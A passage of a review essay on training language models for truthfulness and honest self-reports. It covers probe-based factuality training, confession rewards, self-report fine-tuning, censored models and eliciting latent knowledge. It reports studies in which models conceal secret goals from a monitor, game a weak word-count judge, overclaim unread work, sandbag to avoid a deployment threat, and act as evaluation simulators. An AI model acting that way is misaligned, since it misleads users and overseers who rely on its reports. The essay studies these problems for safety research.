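Every model did best when trained on its own text, filtered by the probe. Even a random selection of a model's own claims, many of them false, worked about as well as Wikipedia for Mistral and better for the other two models. For Llama-2-Chat, the probe rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies, so there was nothing to train on. On book and film plots, training on accurate summaries lowered Llama-2-Chat's score from 47.4% to 25.8% and Gemma's from 28.7% to 21.4%.

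Mistral became more accurate, but its biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and it refused 29% of requests, up from 1%. The biographies it did write had roughly 8 supported claims each instead of 19, and 2 or 3 unsupported ones instead of 44. Much of the shortening comes from the researchers' decision to match the number of claims across the training sets.

The probe's advantage over the Wikipedia filter was at most about eight points, and it may also partly reflect the models learning to be vague. When the researchers read roughly 100 claims on which the filters disagreed, those that only the probe had kept tended to be less detailed.

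The probe is better described as a predictor of truth labels that uses only information the model already has than as a pure measure of belief. The researchers fitted it to the checking program's verdicts on a separate group of subjects, including 250 people for the biographies. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* treats its output as internal knowledge because those people appear nowhere else in the experiment. The training did carry over to other topics, which counts in favour of the approach. After training on plots alone, Mistral's biographies were 68.6% accurate, though it refused nearly half of the requests.

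### Why unfamiliar facts cause hallucination

Training a model on true text could make it less truthful if many of the facts in the text are new to the model. A model trained to state facts it has no basis for may learn to make claims without a basis more generally, including false ones.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on a version of Google's PaLM 2. To find out what the model already knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten prompts. If none of the answers was right, they classified the fact as unknown. For example, the model placed a town called Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never in Hubbard County, the reference answer. About 36% of the facts in their dataset were unknown.

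They then trained copies of the model on sets with different proportions of unknown facts. The model learned these facts much more slowly than the ones it already knew. As it learned them, it began to get other questions wrong. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If the model learns unknown facts that make up a tenth of the set, its accuracy on new questions falls by about 0.8 percentage points.

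In the extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained one copy only on unknown facts and tested it on questions that the original model had always answered correctly. When they stopped training early, the copy still got 95.6% of them right, but this fell to 55.8% when they let it learn the whole set. Although the fully trained copy probably still had the knowledge, it no longer used it reliably.

The damage also spread to unrelated kinds of questions. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming a company's founder, which fits the explanation that it had learned a general habit of making unsupported claims. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a later finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

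A developer can prevent most of the harm by stopping early or by removing the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the facts in the training set were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%, and the model answered 58.7% of questions. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% and right answers from 43% to about 36%.

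Training on facts that the model got right only some of the time led to 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right, so the results don't support training a model only on its most confident claims. The less certain examples seem to help the model retrieve facts it partly knows, and a strict confidence filter would remove them. This evidence comes from one model and short questions, although the results for long biographies point the same way.

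Reinforcement learning is probably less prone to the problem, because it only rewards answers the model wrote itself and so can't reward a fact the model never states.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, use both belief and truth to choose what to reward. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the original model and check the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims form a checklist, and the model later earns more reward the more of the list it covers. If the eight answers say that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes and taught at Oxford, the list keeps Warsaw and the prizes, and the model loses reward for omitting either one. The list excludes facts that never came up in the samples and, as long as the check works, errors the model firmly believes. Li and colleagues also fit a separate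 reward model to the same Wikipedia verdicts to score claims that aren't on the list. In their tests, rewards that used only the share of supported claims led models to leave out facts they knew, and the checklist gave a better balance.

### Rewards from the model's internal activity

Sampling 20 answers for every claim is slow, and reinforcement learning produces new claims at every step. A probe is much cheaper to run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, has used probes as rewards in a method called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied it to Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. It works like this:

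1. Gemma writes a long answer, and a probe picks out the parts that make checkable claims.
2. Another probe estimates how likely each claim is to be false. Suppose it flags the claim that Marie Curie taught at Oxford.
3. In a separate conversation, Gemma decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short passage to go with its decision. A retraction might say that it isn't sure where Curie taught, and a correction might say that she taught in Paris.
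4. A probe for retractions or a probe for corrections grades the passage. Both read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as the copy processes the text. The copy also judges whether the passage is readable and on topic, and the reward is the product of these scores.
5. The training algorithm makes high-scoring passages more likely.

Because the probes read a frozen copy of the model, only different text can change the score. If they read the model in training, it could raise its reward by changing its internal activity while writing the same false text. The model could still find false wording that scores well, but Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of this, and after training the probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activity. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026) also got better results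 from a frozen copy than from probes that they kept updating, in a test on harmful answers.

The full system, in which Gemma drafts 32 passages for each flagged claim and the probes choose the best, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections while Gemma was still writing the answer, so that later sentences built on fewer errors. The remaining 13 were the net effect of fixing or retracting the flagged claims themselves.

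Much of this reduction doesn't depend on the reward. The untrained Gemma, with the same probes and inserted passages, already achieved a reduction of about 31%. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, puts the effect on later sentences alone at 24.9 points for the untrained model. The modest 10-point improvement is therefore the clearest measure of what the training did to Gemma's ordinary writing. The answers stayed about as detailed, with 63.4 checkable claims per answer from the trained model and 63.6 from the original, whereas the biographies in the fine-tuning experiments shrank.

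RLFR still depends on truth labels. To fit the probes, Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check about 5 million of Gemma's claims with web searches. Gemini checked each claim twice, and they treated the claim as undecided if the verdicts differed. Gemini also graded the retractions and corrections that the reward probes learned from. The reward therefore approximates the judgments of a grader that can search the web, using less compute but only the information that Gemma represents internally. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, likewise fit their internal signal to pairs of true and false answers before using it as a reward.

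The advantage is that the grader only has to label the data once. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini would have cost about $344,000. These figures exclude the cost of the original labelling. They also used Gemini to measure the final hallucination rate, so any systematic mistake in its judgements would have affected the labels, the probes and the reported result.

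### What happens to confident errors

The model that wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia could write two short texts, each with one true claim that has a confidence of 0.95. The first text adds that Sydney is the capital, with a confidence of 0.70. The second adds another true claim, with a confidence of 0.40. The average confidence is 0.825 for the first text and 0.675 for the second, so confidence labels give a higher score to the text with the false claim. A fact-check would score the first text 50% and the second 100%.

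If the model is well calibrated, pairs like this are a minority, and training on confidence will remove more falsehoods than it promotes. But the falsehoods it removes are claims the model was unsure of. Training still rewards the errors the model is confident in, so some of them should become more common.

The balance seems to vary by subject in the counts from Tian and colleagues. In biographies, confidence labels brought errors about as low as fact-checking did, so most of the original errors were probably guesses. In medicine, confidence labels left more errors than fact-checking did, and Llama-1, the only model trained on its own beliefs, made slightly more errors than before. Perhaps medical misconceptions appear often enough in the pretraining text for a model to repeat them consistently, while an invented date in a biography varies from sample to sample.

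The remaining errors are also harder to catch, since asking again won't reveal an error that the model repeats. Readers who have noticed the improvement may check the model's answers less often.

Probes could do better, because developers fit them to truth labels. A false claim might leave some trace in the model's activity even when the model repeats it every time. The RLFR results suggest this works only some of the time. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of those, so about a third of its hallucinations ended in a proper correction or retraction. When the untrained Gemma was told that a grader had flagged one of its unsupported claims, it kept the claim 39.5% of the time. Only 14.7% of its corrections fixed the error, while 69.4% of its retractions were sound. A model can learn to withdraw a claim without knowing the right answer,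 so for most confident errors, the best result such a reward can realistically produce is "I'm not sure."

Probes can also fail when the text already contains an error. Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, studied models that use tools to work through tasks in several steps. They took records in which an earlier step was wrong and wrote two kinds of next step, one that carried the mistake forward smoothly and one that repaired it. Probes on the model's hidden states, which most probes use, performed at or below chance at telling which step was correct, and tended to score the step that agreed with the earlier mistake higher. Used as a reward, such a probe would penalize a model for fixing its own error. A probe on the model's attention, meaning which earlier words it draws on at each point, performed well above chance. Kim and colleagues therefore use attention to correct the hidden-state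 probe, again after fitting both to labelled examples.

If a model's later judgements are biased towards what it has already written, early corrections should help more than late ones. This may partly explain why inserting corrections into unfinished answers contributed more than anything else in RLFR.

Rewarding confidence is fairly safe for honesty in the narrow sense, because it gives a model little reason to say things it disbelieves. Truth labels can give it such a reason when it is confidently wrong. But rewarding confidence gives no credit for saying "probably". In Tian and colleagues' scoring, a doubtful claim lowers the average even if the text marks it as doubtful, so the model scores best by leaving it out. A user who would have wanted to know about a 40% chance of a drug interaction may then not be told.

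Prasad and colleagues suggest reducing errors further by sending a claim to an expensive grader whenever the probes are unsure about it. This would be a sensible use of money for doubtful claims, but it would miss errors that the probes are confident about. To find those, a developer would also have to send the grader a random sample of the claims that the probes accept.

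## Training models to admit errors, and the effect on concealment

Most of the training signals so far score the claims in an answer, so they do little to discourage a model from leaving something out. This matters more when models work through long tasks and people read the final report instead of checking the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on jobs that required them to read a set of files. The models left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

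A developer can ask the model afterwards what it did and train it to answer honestly. The label then applies to a statement such as "my last answer was false", and the developer again has to choose whether the admission should match the facts or what the model believed.

### Self-report fine-tuning

In *Spilling the Beans*, published in November 2025, Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Daniel Tan introduced a method called self-report fine-tuning. They used GPT-4.1 to write 385 high-school questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and made two short conversations from each question. In one, the model answers correctly, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model says yes. In the other, the model answers wrongly and then admits it. For example, when asked for the term for cell death caused by injury or disease, the model says "apoptosis" instead of "necrosis", then says it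 wasn't telling the truth.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the wrong first answers, so the model learned to give false answers as well as to admit them. On new questions of the same kind, it gave false answers 39% of the time. When shown a right or wrong first answer, it was 96% accurate in saying whether the answer was true.

They then tested whether the habit carried over to more serious concealment. The model worked through four long tasks. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, contained a goal and an instruction to keep it confidential. In one task, the model arranged travel for conference visitors while favouring American Airlines, despite much higher fares. In another, it posed as a tutor while trying to get the user's email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked it to choose between the statement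 that it had a secret goal and the statement that it didn't.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P, the share of admissions that are correct, with recall R, the share of secret goals that the model admits:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

A model that never admits anything scores 0, and a perfect score is 1. Before training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal, so it scored 0. After training, it scored 0.98 and falsely admitted to a goal in at most 1% of cases. When asked follow-up questions, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, compared with none before training. This held in three of the four tasks even when the prompt supplied an innocent cover story.

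The trained model's score still depended on how the question was worded. It scored only 0.32 and 0.55 on two questions about whether its responses were harmful, partly because booking overpriced flights isn't obviously harmful.

The training changed what the model admitted, but the model still completed the secret goals about as often as before. Another model that monitored the transcripts caught nothing in three of the four tasks, so the admissions revealed behaviour that the monitor had missed.

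### Admissions that match the truth or the belief

GPT-4.1 generally knows the answers to high-school questions, so an admission that matches the facts also matches its beliefs. To separate the two, the researchers used the very hard questions mentioned earlier, which GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. They came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written for experts. The two training sets had the same first answers and opposite admissions:

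| First answer | Admission matching the truth | Admission matching the belief |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer, which the model rejects | "Yes, that was true" | "No, that was false" |
| The model's usual wrong answer | "No, that was false" | "Yes, that was true" |

The transfer to secret goals largely disappeared with the first kind of admission. Much of it returned with the second kind, even though all of those admissions were factually wrong.

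The recovery was incomplete, possibly because the belief estimates were noisy. The researchers accepted wrong answers that the model gave as little as 70% of the time, so some may not have reflected firm beliefs. In a separate test, reversing a random tenth of the admissions also weakened the transfer.

This conflict is a practical problem because truth labels are the obvious choice for such training. A developer can avoid most of the conflict by training on easy questions that the model reliably gets right. On harder questions, they would need to estimate what the model believes before writing the admission.

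The evidence comes from one model, GPT-4.1, whose secret goals were in its prompt. It only had to repeat instructions it could still read in order to confess. If it had acquired a goal during training instead, it might have no instructions to repeat, even if it were disposed to confess.

Confessing also meant disobeying the prompt. When system instructions conflicted with a user's request, the model followed the system instructions 72% of the time before self-report training and 61% after. Some of the apparent honesty may therefore be weaker obedience. But weaker obedience can't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of admission, because both training sets had the same first answers.

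### Admitting mistakes the model makes naturally

Training a model to give false answers is an awkward way to make it honest. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li, two of whom had worked on the original method, tried to avoid this by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 already makes. They asked it each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, ten times and kept the questions it got right 40% to 80% of the time. They then compared two training sets built from these questions, one where the wrong first answers were the model's own and one where they were options it had never chosen.

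The model trained on never-chosen answers scored close to the maximum at admitting secret goals, and the one trained on its own mistakes scored much lower. The gap also appeared when a prompt told the models to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on never-chosen answers had a confession rate 48 points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, no better than for the untrained model.

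This seems to contradict *Spilling the Beans*, which reports that the method works when a model admits falsehoods it produces itself. In that experiment, training only on the admissions, with the false answers supplied as context, removed most of the transfer. Some of it returned when the prompt instructed the model to answer falsely.

The studies seem to contradict each other because both use the term "on-policy" for answers the model produces itself. In the original study, these answers were falsehoods that the researchers had trained or told the model to give, usually on questions it could answer. In the later study, they were natural mistakes on questions where the model was unsure. In both studies, the training that worked taught the model to state an answer it had good reason to reject, and then to admit that the answer was false.

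The model probably has to learn the false answers because it was already honest about errors in answers supplied to it. Before training, GPT-4.1 correctly judged whether 99% of the supplied answers were true, so the admissions taught it very little. Training it only to give false answers cut that figure to 72% (guessing would score 50%). The full method therefore seems to create a tendency to misreport and correct it at the same time, and the correction carries over to other situations.

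Training a model to admit its natural mistakes may transfer badly because the model half believes them, so that admitting one teaches it about the subject and not about honesty. But Chaurasia and colleagues found evidence against a simple version of this explanation. Training on mistakes the model made about 13% of the time transferred as badly as training on ones it made about 65% of the time. Perhaps even a weakly held answer counts as a guess, and only an answer the model rejects outright works as a lie. The experiment can't settle this, because every answer the model fully rejected also came from outside the model.

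### The cost of learning false answers

Chaurasia and colleagues also measured errors on short factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly. The model trained on never-chosen answers got 48% wrong, the one trained with the original method got 43% wrong, and the one trained on natural mistakes got 11% wrong. They report the untrained model's error rate as 9% in one place and essentially zero in another, but the first two models made far more errors than either figure. They conclude that the original method is suitable for auditing a model but not for training one that people will use.

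*Spilling the Beans* reports no significant loss on three difficult tests of science, maths and expert knowledge, as long as the prompt told the model to reason step by step. The damage may therefore be greatest on short questions that resemble the training data.

A developer can leave the working model unchanged and train a separate copy to report on it. When Li, Phuong and Tan showed the original model's transcripts to a trained copy, its F1 score fell only from 0.98 to 0.90, but cover stories now succeeded against it in all four tasks. *Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps the honest behaviour in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the developer switches on only for questioning. Because the adapter is off during normal work, training it can't make that work worse.

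Teaching a model to state falsehoods could also make it more dishonest in general, although the available evidence suggests the effect is weak. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer bloggers' gender from their posts, which it got wrong 29% of the time. They then trained copies of the model on either its correct or its incorrect answers, with the reasoning included. Training on incorrect answers reduced pro-government framing on unrelated questions about Chinese politics by about 14 percentage points, and so did training on correct answers.

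They then selected 34 persuasive wrong answers. A probe on the model's activity recovered the right gender 74% of the time, which suggests that the model often represented the truth while arguing for the wrong answer. Training on these answers increased pro-government framing but did not increase lying on MASK. This result is somewhat reassuring about truth labels that occasionally conflict with a model's beliefs, although 34 examples are too few to rule out a larger effect.

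### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI has tried rewarding admissions during reinforcement learning. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which a model completes a task and is then asked for a confession. In the confession, the model lists what a good answer should have done, states whether its own answer did each thing, and reports any uncertainties or conflicts. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the first model keeps whatever reward it earned on the task.

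Suppose that a model has earned one point by cheating on a coding test. It earns another point if a judge accepts its account of what it did, and the judge accepts 90% of honest confessions and 50% of false denials. If the model lost its task point by confessing, honesty would earn 0.9 points on average and denial would earn 1.5. When the rewards are separate, the model keeps its task point, so honesty earns 1.9 and denial still earns 1.5. Honesty then earns more even if the judge accepts many false denials, as long as it accepts honest confessions more often.

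Barak and colleagues expect this condition to hold because an honest confession is easy to check. The model can point to the line of code that tricked the test, while a judge without that help would have to search the whole program. The model also isn't penalised for what it reveals. In *Avoiding AI Deception*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that penalising lies caught by a detector sometimes made models honest and sometimes taught them to evade the detector.

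To test the idea, OpenAI used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks specified how many words each sentence should have, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length. In a letter from a chef, for instance, it put "(12)" after an 11-word greeting. As training continued, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. For the chef's letter, the model confessed that it had annotated the sentences without meeting the word counts.

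This is good evidence that a judge too weak to grade an answer can still help train a model to give an honest account of it. The experiment had no comparison model that learned the same trick without confession training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the confession reward.

The confession judge needs no reference answers, so OpenAI can add confessions to any reinforcement learning task. But the judge has no direct access to what the model believes. A model that misreads its instructions and sincerely reports full compliance is honest in the narrow sense, even though its confession is wrong. Barak and colleagues found that confessions failed more often when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved intentionally. More pressure to be honest would probably not fix failures caused by confusion.

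They also compared confessions before and after a newer training run, using tests for particular kinds of misbehaviour. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to say that its misbehaviour had made it fail an objective, when before it might have said it was unsure. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which a model could avoid a threat to its deployment by deliberately scoring below 50%. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why.

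A confession also covers only what the developer thinks to ask about. A model's written reasoning can reveal problems that nobody anticipated. In many of OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read the reasoning did better than one that read the confession.

### Whether training adds anything to a good prompt

Critics of the confession results have questioned whether the training made the model more honest. The model already confessed fairly well before the training when given a detailed prompt, and OpenAI's tests were not designed to make it lie in its confessions. If it rarely lied in them, the training had few lies to correct and may mainly have taught it to be more thorough. OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the failed confessions they examined, before or after training, which fits this explanation.

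More thorough confessions are still useful, but to show that training improves honesty, OpenAI would need to start with a model that lies when asked to confess, then compare the effect of training with that of a well-written prompt. Similarly, the admissions-only version of self-report training failed because the model was already honest on its training examples.

Prompting can be a strong baseline. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave 100 work logs to GPT-5.6 Sol. In each log a data query never returned, and each was followed by a question that needed the missing data. When asked directly about missing data, the model identified the gap in every log. When it just answered the question, it failed to mention the gap in 73 logs. Adding "Be honest in your response" cut this to nine, though most of the answers still used the incomplete data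 and only added a caveat.

Rocchia also asked the model for a structured record alongside the answer, with a section for anything unresolved. In 70 cases the answer still omitted the gap, and in all 70 the record omitted it too. The model had not been trained to fill in the record honestly, so this isn't a test of OpenAI's method, but it does show that a separate place to disclose problems isn't enough by itself.

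In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect lies, using lies told by open models. On unfamiliar cases, these detectors barely outperformed models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often beat them.

### Models trained to deny facts they know

Most tests of honesty training use models that researchers have told or trained to lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a more natural test, using open models that Chinese developers have trained to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The Qwen3 models often make false claims about these subjects but occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have some of the knowledge.

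The researchers collected 90 questions and more than 1,500 relevant facts, which they took from an uncensored model's answers and checked with another model. They then fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on general examples of honesty. In some examples, the model answers honestly despite a prompt that encourages deception, and in others it admits that it deceived the user in its previous answer. None of the examples concerned the censored subjects.

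The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, revealed 73% of the facts across ten answers per question, up from 26%. The training data didn't contain these facts, so the model must already have known them. This is strong evidence that honesty training can make a model conceal less of what it learned in ordinary training. The experiments that put secret goals in a prompt could not show this.

Fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples also made the models more truthful, though less so than the honesty examples did. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because further training of any kind weakens the censorship. The type of data still matters, because fine-tuning on the same chat questions with answers written by DeepSeek made the models less honest. No method eliminated false answers.

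When asked to confess, the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, could often identify its false answers, but it also called some true ones false. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. When the researchers attributed the same answers to another model, both models judged them almost as well as an uncensored model did. The smaller model could therefore recognise many of the falsehoods, but asking it to confess did not reveal this.

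### What models cannot report about themselves

Models also predict their own behaviour more accurately when the question doesn't use the word "you". In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models on nine sets of tasks, counting versions with and without reasoning as separate models. They measured how often each model did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and compared this with the model's predictions.

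| What the model predicted | Correlation with its measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its own behaviour, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own behaviour, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The behaviour of "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the model's behaviour perfectly across situations, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The models' predictions about themselves were no better than their predictions about AI agents in general, so the models showed little sign of special self-knowledge.

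They were also biased. On six sets of tasks where a high rate would be harmful, models working from a description gave estimates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's assurance that it wouldn't do something harmful is therefore weak evidence. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) likewise found an average correlation of only 0.09 between models' descriptions of themselves and human ratings of their behaviour.

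Confessing to a recent action should be easier than forecasting, since the model can reread what it did. These results are more worrying for questions about general tendencies or about goals that a model acquired in training. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the fine-tuning.

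Models deliberately trained to misbehave are an imperfect substitute for this kind of test. *Did you lie?* surveyed seven families of such models and found only limited evidence that most of them believed the truths they were supposed to be lying about. If a model believes the falsehood, training it to report its beliefs honestly won't make it confess.

Models can also confess to things that aren't true. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that confession rates among 14 models with implanted quirks varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model without an implanted quirk still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession about collecting data and keeping users engaged, and its details came largely from the question. An auditor can check the record when a model confesses to not reading a file or to faking a test,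 but a confession to a hidden motive is much harder to verify. Rewarding that kind of confession without other evidence could teach a model to invent one.

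## When the model knows more than its labellers

A confession to a hidden motive is hard to label because only the model can know whether it is true. As models improve, people will also struggle to label more and more ordinary answers. How long truth labels stay useful depends on their source, because human judgement, reference texts and mechanical checkers fail at very different levels of model ability.

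### How far each kind of label reaches

Human judgement fails first, because raters can label an answer reliably only if they can tell whether it is right. Once a model's errors are too subtle for them to spot, their labels mostly reflect how convincing the answers are. This already happened in the RLHF experiment where evaluators misjudged more answers after the model was trained than before. More time, better tools and discussion with colleagues help, but only up to a point.

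Labellers can use reference texts to check claims they couldn't judge on their own. Someone with no medical training can often label an answer correctly by comparing it with a textbook. But the textbook contains only what people have already discovered and written down. If a model works out from existing studies that two drugs interact dangerously, but nobody has published this, the labeller will find no support for a true and important claim.

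A mechanical checker can label answers that no person could have produced. To use a proof checker such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes the proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program then checks each step, which takes no insight, so it can confirm proofs it couldn't have found. Its label is as reliable on a research proof as on a student's exercise. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents, that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

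People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. A failed proof also doesn't show that a claim is false, so the checker confirms only one of the two verdicts. The same situation led models to bluff about buggy programs. The larger limit is that most questions have no checker. For example, nobody can express "this research plan is worth a year's work" in Lean.

### Labels made from expert opinion

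Research proposals are a good test of how useful labels are when experts can rely only on their own judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

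Before the discussion, the researchers agreed with each other barely more often than chance. A researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. For every other combination of confidence and stage, it was between 42% and 59%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

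The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the gap arose because models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies a score of about 23% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models scored 17 percentage points higher on those 18 pairs.

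The labels are also less reliable than the 77% figure suggests. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal in total. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which plan worked better. The comparison also somewhat favours the humans, because they could talk to a colleague before finalising their scores and the models could not.

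Some arithmetic shows what this does to the benchmark as a measure of truth. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher identifies it with probability x, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

x² + (1 − x)² = 0.77,

which gives x ≈ 0.87. A model with perfect judgement would then score about 87%, because it would disagree with every wrong label. If the researchers also share a bias, say towards a fashionable technique, their agreement overstates their accuracy, and a model that has learned the bias will outscore one that always picks the better proposal. Training on these labels would reward the model for predicting researchers' opinions, whether or not the opinions were right.

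Researchers can sometimes judge a model by measured results instead of expert opinion. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding model carried out. The test measures how much computing a model needs to match the best human expert's score on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. TasteVal and TASTE measure different skills, and neither covers all of what researchers call taste, but only TasteVal can show that a model has beaten the experts, because a measured outcome settles who chose the better experiments. On TASTE, such a model would look like one that often got the answer wrong.

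Safety researchers often lack such outcomes, for example when they forecast the risks of systems that don't exist yet or judge whether a model meant to deceive someone. Those are also questions on which a developer would most want an honest answer from a model that knew more than its labellers.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu's 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describes the general problem of training a model to report what it knows when the people training it can't check. "Latent" here means hidden from the person asking. The model may know more because it has information that the person lacks, or because it understands shared information better. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. Its operators receive both data streams but can't interpret the laser data, which is a cloud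 of points, so the drone may have a much better idea of how far away an object is.

At least two kinds of model give the same answers on every question the labellers can check. One reports its own best guess, and the other gives the answer it predicts the evaluator would accept. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called the second kind a "human simulator". Friedl and colleagues call it an "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator could also be a program or another model.

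Their main example is a weather reporter. The model receives a report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. During training, it earns one point if its answer matches the measurement and nothing otherwise. The developers also want to know whether the sun was shining, but nobody measured that. Sunshine affects the temperature and the other measurements, so the model may be able to infer it. But the developers can't score its answer, because a reward can only depend on things they observe.

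Suppose a report from a winter day gives −3°C, no rain and no wind. The model has learned that cold, still, dry winter days usually have clear skies, so it puts the chance of sunshine at 80%. The developers associate sunshine with warmth, so they would guess there was none.

| Question | Model's best guess | What the evaluator would accept | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature? | −3°C | −3°C | One point for either kind of model |
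| Rainfall? | None | None | One point for either kind of model |
| Was the sun shining? | Yes | No | None, since nobody can score it |

An honest model answers yes to the last question, while an evaluation simulator answers no. The developers will probably find the simulator's answer more plausible, and they cannot tell from the training record which kind of model they have.

### Why correct labels cannot guarantee honesty

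An obvious remedy is to find some sunshine data. Suppose the developers borrow a sunshine recorder for one summer and use it to label every answer correctly. Friedl and colleagues prove that even this doesn't guarantee an honest model. Their theorem has three premises:

- The evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the situations used for training.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in some other situation, such as a winter without the recorder.
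- The training method is indifferent between models that perform perfectly in training, so that for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

The conclusion is that training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. The proof is short:

1. Define two goals. The first pays one point for the answer that is most probably true, given what the model observes. The second pays one point for the answer that the evaluator will give.
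2. Throughout the summer the evaluator is right, so the two goals favour exactly the same answers.
3. In winter the evaluator is sometimes wrong. On the cold, clear day, "yes" earns a point under the first goal and nothing under the second, and "no" does the reverse.
4. Consider a model that understands the weather perfectly and pursues the second goal everywhere. Its summer answers are also the best possible ones under the first goal, so it gets a perfect training score.
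5. Since the training method may produce any model with a perfect score, it may produce this one, which will give false answers in winter although it knows better.

The model in step 4 has learned a different goal that happened to fit the training data. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The problem isn't a mistaken belief about the weather, so better knowledge of the world wouldn't fix it and might make the model a more accurate simulator.

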